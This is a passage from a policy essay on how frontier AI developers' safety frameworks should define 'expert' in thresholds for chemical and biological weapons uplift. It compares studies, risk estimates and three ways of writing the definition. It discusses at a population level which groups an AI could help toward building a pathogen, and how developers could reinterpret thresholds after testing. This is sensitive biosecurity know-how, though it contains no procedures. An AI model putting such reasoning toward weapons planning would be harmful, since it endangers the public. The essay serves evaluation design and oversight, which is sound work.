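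| Laboratory scientist | 7 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Specialist | 8 | 1 | None |

The last column shows why the most skilled person is not always the first to cross the threshold. If the task needs only 7.5, the specialist can do it alone, so a model gives her no uplift except perhaps in speed. A developer that tested only specialists would see them succeed with and without the model and might conclude that it was harmless, even though half a point of help would be enough for the laboratory scientist to succeed. The earliest warning comes from testing people whose skill is just below what the task requires, and who they are depends on the task.

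*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) treats everyone with a lot of training like the specialist in the last column. The researchers recruited 527 people without expertise, and for biology they excluded anyone with a degree in the subject. One of their reasons was that people with more skill can already plan or carry out a CBRN attack without a model.

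That seems much too broad. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that only about 20% of people with doctorates in laboratory biology could make a virus in a laboratory without AI. If that is roughly right, about four in five of them still have something to gain. Gupta and colleagues also worried that including skilled people would inflate the measured uplift, but people who can already do a task show little uplift when a tester compares them with equally skilled people who have no model.

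### When the model helps some people more than others

A model may add more to some people's scores than to others'. If it adds 4 points to the doctorate holder and only 0.5 to the specialist, the doctorate holder reaches 9 and can do the task, while the specialist reaches 8.5 and can't. The model now crosses the threshold about doctorate holders first, instead of the one about specialists.

A specialist with a model can end up behind a less skilled person with the same model, because a single score hides different kinds of skill. Suppose the task needs a 9 in both design and breadth of knowledge. The doctorate holder has 9 for design and 5 for breadth, and the specialist has 8 for design and 9 for breadth. A model that adds 4 to anyone's breadth but only 0.5 to their design brings the doctorate holder up to the required level in both, while the specialist still falls short in design.

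In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps and found that when the steps were of unequal difficulty, the hardest one mostly determined who succeeded. An AI model therefore gives the most help to people whose hardest step is one it does well.

Existing tests only hint at who that is. Anthropic's red-teamers said its model helped most in the areas they knew least about, much as the invented model helps with breadth. But Anthropic's chemistry tests and OpenAI's inconclusive 2024 trial suggested the opposite.

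Studies of novices don't resolve this, because they don't show how much an expert would have gained. In one study that Gupta and colleagues list, novices with a model were about four times as accurate on biology tasks done at a computer. In another, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and the model brought no significant gain on the main measure. These results suggest that models help beginners more with knowledge than with practical work.

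Even with perfect data, the answer could depend on how one measures the gain. Righetti estimated how many people could make a virus before and after the arrival of an AI system that coaches them well in laboratory work and planning.

| Group | People | Able without AI | Able with AI | Gain in percentage points | Times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | About 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 20 | 2 |
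| Bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | About 20 million | 1% | 11% | 10 | 11 |
| Other people | About 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 | 10 |

The doctorate holders gain most in percentage points, but the number of capable people grows fastest among those with bachelor's degrees. These are one researcher's rounded estimates, and the 10-point gain is an assumption that defines his scenario. Even so, two developers could look at the same results and reach different but correct conclusions about which group gained more.

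The limited evidence weakly suggests that scientists working outside their speciality gain more from AI than specialists working inside it, at least in written work. If so, a developer that defines "expert" very narrowly may get its warning late. For novel threats, the evidence is too limited to favour either group.

### Some expert, a typical expert or the best one

Choosing which group counts as experts does not fully settle the threshold, because members of the group differ. OpenAI's Critical threshold, under which a model "can enable an expert", could mean that the model has enabled one expert once or that it can enable most experts.

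Suppose the doctorate holders in the first example score from 3 to 8, with 5 as the typical score. If the task needs a 9 and the model helps everyone equally, it must add 1 point for the best of them to succeed, 4 for a typical one and 6 for all of them. The 3-point gap between the best and the typical doctorate holder is as large as the gap between the specialist and the doctorate holder in the first example. A framework could define "expert" as someone with a doctorate and still not specify whether it means the best, a typical one or all of them.

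"Some expert" is the most literal reading. It gives the same answer as "the best expert" when a model helps everyone equally, but the answers differ if the task needs 7.5. The best doctorate holder, at 8, needs no help, while a colleague at 7.4 needs only a tenth of a point. In a group of thousands, someone is probably just short of the level that almost any task needs, so on this reading nearly any useful model would cross the threshold.

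A threshold defined by "some expert" is also hard to test. If a model enables one expert in a hundred, a trial with 25 experts will include none of the experts it enables about 78% of the time (0.99²⁵). Testing whether the model helps a typical expert is much easier, but it could help a dangerous minority long before it helps the typical expert.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI does not specify what share of novices a model must help. A similar objection applies to experts. A share of 0.01% would be 23 of the roughly 230,000 people with recent American doctorates in biology, but less than one of the 2,000 to 3,000 with doctorates in virology. A framework would therefore need to define the group as well as the share.

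Readers of OpenAI's 2023 beta had to make a similar guess. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz assumed that a clause about enabling "anyone" meant an average person, because very few things are possible for literally everyone.

Righetti avoids the problem by specifying a share of people. His threshold for laboratory coaching is met when a randomised trial finds that an additional 10% of people with science or engineering bachelor's degrees can make a pathogen as complex as influenza. Anthropic did something similar with its panel of red-teamers, deciding that a top rating from a third of them would be a meaningful sign. Stating a figure lets people dispute where the threshold is set.

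A model crosses the threshold in Amazon's framework only if it lets a non-expert "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. Gupta and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon, found no other company with an explicit reliability criterion for these weapons. To measure reliability, they asked reviewers how likely each plan was to succeed and averaged the answers. The average is a reasonable measure of danger, but it doesn't show whether the model helps the typical user a little or a few users a lot.

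### How many people the definition covers

A broad definition of "expert" covers many people who could misuse a model, while a narrow one covers a few who could do more with it. The danger each group adds depends on how many of its members would try, how much the model would help them and how much harm they would do if they succeeded.

In a hypothetical population of 200,000 doctorate holders and 500 specialists, each person has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in any year. A model raises a doctorate holder's chance of success by 2 percentage points and a specialist's by 40.

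| | Doctorate holders, known threat | Specialists, known threat | Specialists, novel threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.2 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Rise in the chance of success | 2 points | 40 points | 40 points |
| Extra successes per year | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Extra expected deaths per year | 4 | 0.2 | 20 |

For the known threat, the doctorate holders add 20 times as much expected harm as the specialists, although the model helps each doctorate holder far less. If only the specialists can use the model to create a novel threat that kills 100 times as many people, they add five times as much expected harm as the doctorate holders. This supports OpenAI's decision to pair experts with novel threats, but only if few other people could create one.

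The example assumes that both groups are equally willing to attack, which may be wrong. OpenAI's 2023 argument about reputation implies that experts are less willing than others. Righetti, by contrast, estimates that among people able to make a virus, someone with a doctorate has about a 0.3 in a million chance of trying in a given year, ten times his figure for someone with a bachelor's degree. If the specialists in the example were ten times as willing as the doctorate holders, the extra deaths they cause through the known threat would rise from 0.2 to 2, still half the larger group's total.

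In Righetti's model, the AI coach raises the yearly chance that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. It also raises the number of people able to carry out the work undetected from about 89,000 to 981,000. The model includes only about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, so most of the people added must come from the less trained groups. If the AI also helps discover new viruses, expected deaths rise to 50,000 a year. The uncertainty is very large, with a 90% range of roughly 1,000 to 300,000 deaths a year for the coach alone, so the figures are more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for predicting deaths.

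A model can also change which group matters more. Sandberg and Nelson found that if an attack takes many steps, a powerful actor is the likely culprit even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits. For example, suppose 1,000 amateurs each have a 50% chance of completing any step and one expert has a 90% chance. If they all attempt a 15-step attack, the expected number of successes is about 0.03 for the amateurs combined and 0.2 for the expert. With five steps, it is about 31 for the amateurs and 0.6 for the expert. A narrow definition might therefore suit today's models but fit badly once models can remove most of the steps.

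### Whether a framework should define the word

The best argument for defining "expert" is that it would let outsiders check a developer's decision. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that companies' thresholds often don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert, and warns that the companies' tests may underestimate risk as a result. A definition would help readers notice when a company had tested the wrong people, though it would not prevent the mistake. OpenAI also requires any category of risk it tracks to be measurable, and it is difficult to measure help to an expert without deciding who counts as one.

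A fixed definition also prevents a developer from moving the threshold after seeing the results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that thresholds be agreed on when a test is designed, "not debated during evaluation". Without such an agreement, a company whose model greatly helps people with doctorates could decide that "expert" had meant world-leading specialists all along. It could do this honestly, because both readings are reasonable and people tend to find the convenient one more convincing.

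In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the result depended on where the researchers set the threshold. Reviewers rated the instruction behind 19% of the biological plans made with the model as expert-level or better. The threshold was 10%, so the model met it, but it would not have met a threshold of 20%. The researchers chose 10% after discussion with specialists, and no scientific finding requires that figure. But they set it before collecting data, so they could not have chosen it to fit the result.

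Opponents of a fixed definition can reply that any credential is a poor proxy for skill. Even in this careful study, help as good as a doctoral student's counted as only "near expert" on the rating scale, yet an advanced doctoral student could qualify as an expert reviewer.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because a threshold classifies models, not people. Exam marks alone are a poor way to choose a surgeon, but they can be good enough for comparing two large groups of students. A rule that wrongly excludes one excellent technician does little harm if the people it includes are, as a group, about as skilled as the attackers the developer has in mind. The rule fails when the error affects the whole group, as it would if most of the recruits had never worked in a laboratory.

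A more serious worry is that a company might apply the definition correctly but ignore the danger. Mowshowitz warned in 2023 that safety requirements lose their value if a company treats them as boxes to tick. A precise threshold gives a careless developer an excuse not to treat a worrying model as having crossed it, even though a cautious developer could do so under a vague one. A framework could reduce this problem by always counting a model that meets the definition as over the threshold, while still letting the company declare a crossing on other evidence.

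A detailed definition might also help attackers. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that biological information, rather than material, is increasingly the main security concern. If a framework described exactly which skill a weapons programme lacks, the programme would learn whom to recruit. But a definition such as "a doctorate in virology and five years of recent laboratory work" would not reveal this. A developer could publish that definition and give any sensitive detail to an outside auditor before testing begins.

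Finally, developers that define "expert" will still have to use judgement to weigh several kinds of evidence, but that is not a reason to leave the word undefined. The law defines burglary before a trial starts, and the jury still has to weigh the witnesses, the fingerprints and the alibi. On balance, the case for defining "expert" is stronger, provided that the developer can revise the definition openly between models, but not between a model's test and its rating.

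### Three ways to write the definition

The simplest way to define an expert is by credential. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Amazon does this in its cybersecurity threshold, where a "moderately skilled actor" might have an undergraduate-level understanding of the subject. Gupta and colleagues set a maximum level of training for each field, and a minimum for every field except nuclear weapons. A maximum would also be useful in defining experts, because it would exclude people who need no help. Credentials are easy to check, but they don't show what someone can do now.

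A framework could instead define experts by their performance on a task. Everyone in a trial would first attempt a harmless task, and the developer would count those who met a set standard as experts. This would include skilled technicians without doctorates and exclude biologists who have only worked at a computer. It would also give the developer a rough measure of what each person can do without the model.

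It is hard to choose a task that resembles the dangerous one. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define in novel research. A task with a known answer may identify people who are good at repeating established work, but the Critical threshold concerns people who can do something new.

The third way is to describe the expert's role in a stated scenario. Righetti's "highly skilled" attackers are one to five people with relevant doctorates, possible access to a university laboratory and between $10,000 and $1 million. A more capable group has up to tens of people with doctorates, a moderately sophisticated facility and up to $100 million. These descriptions include the colleagues, equipment and money that determine whether speeding up an expert's work makes a previously unachievable attack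 possible. Google DeepMind's current threshold covers the attacker's resources but not their skill level, while OpenAI's specifies only that the attacker is an expert.

| Form of definition | What outsiders could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Participants' qualifications | Says little about current skill |
| Demonstrated task | The task, the standard and the scores | The task may not resemble novel work |
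| Role in a scenario | Whether the test matched the scenario | Real attackers may not fit it |

A scenario is probably the best starting point, because it can include the other two forms. A developer could describe a small team with a modest laboratory and one experienced virologist, use credentials to find suitable people, and then check their skill with a short task. The developer would still have to state what share of such teams the model must help, and what work it must help them finish that they could not finish without it.

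A scenario can be too specific. A model might greatly help a chemist with a good laboratory but not the virologist with the modest one. The developer could write three or four scenarios and treat the threshold as crossed if the model meets any of them, but testing each would require different experts, who are already the hardest participants to find.
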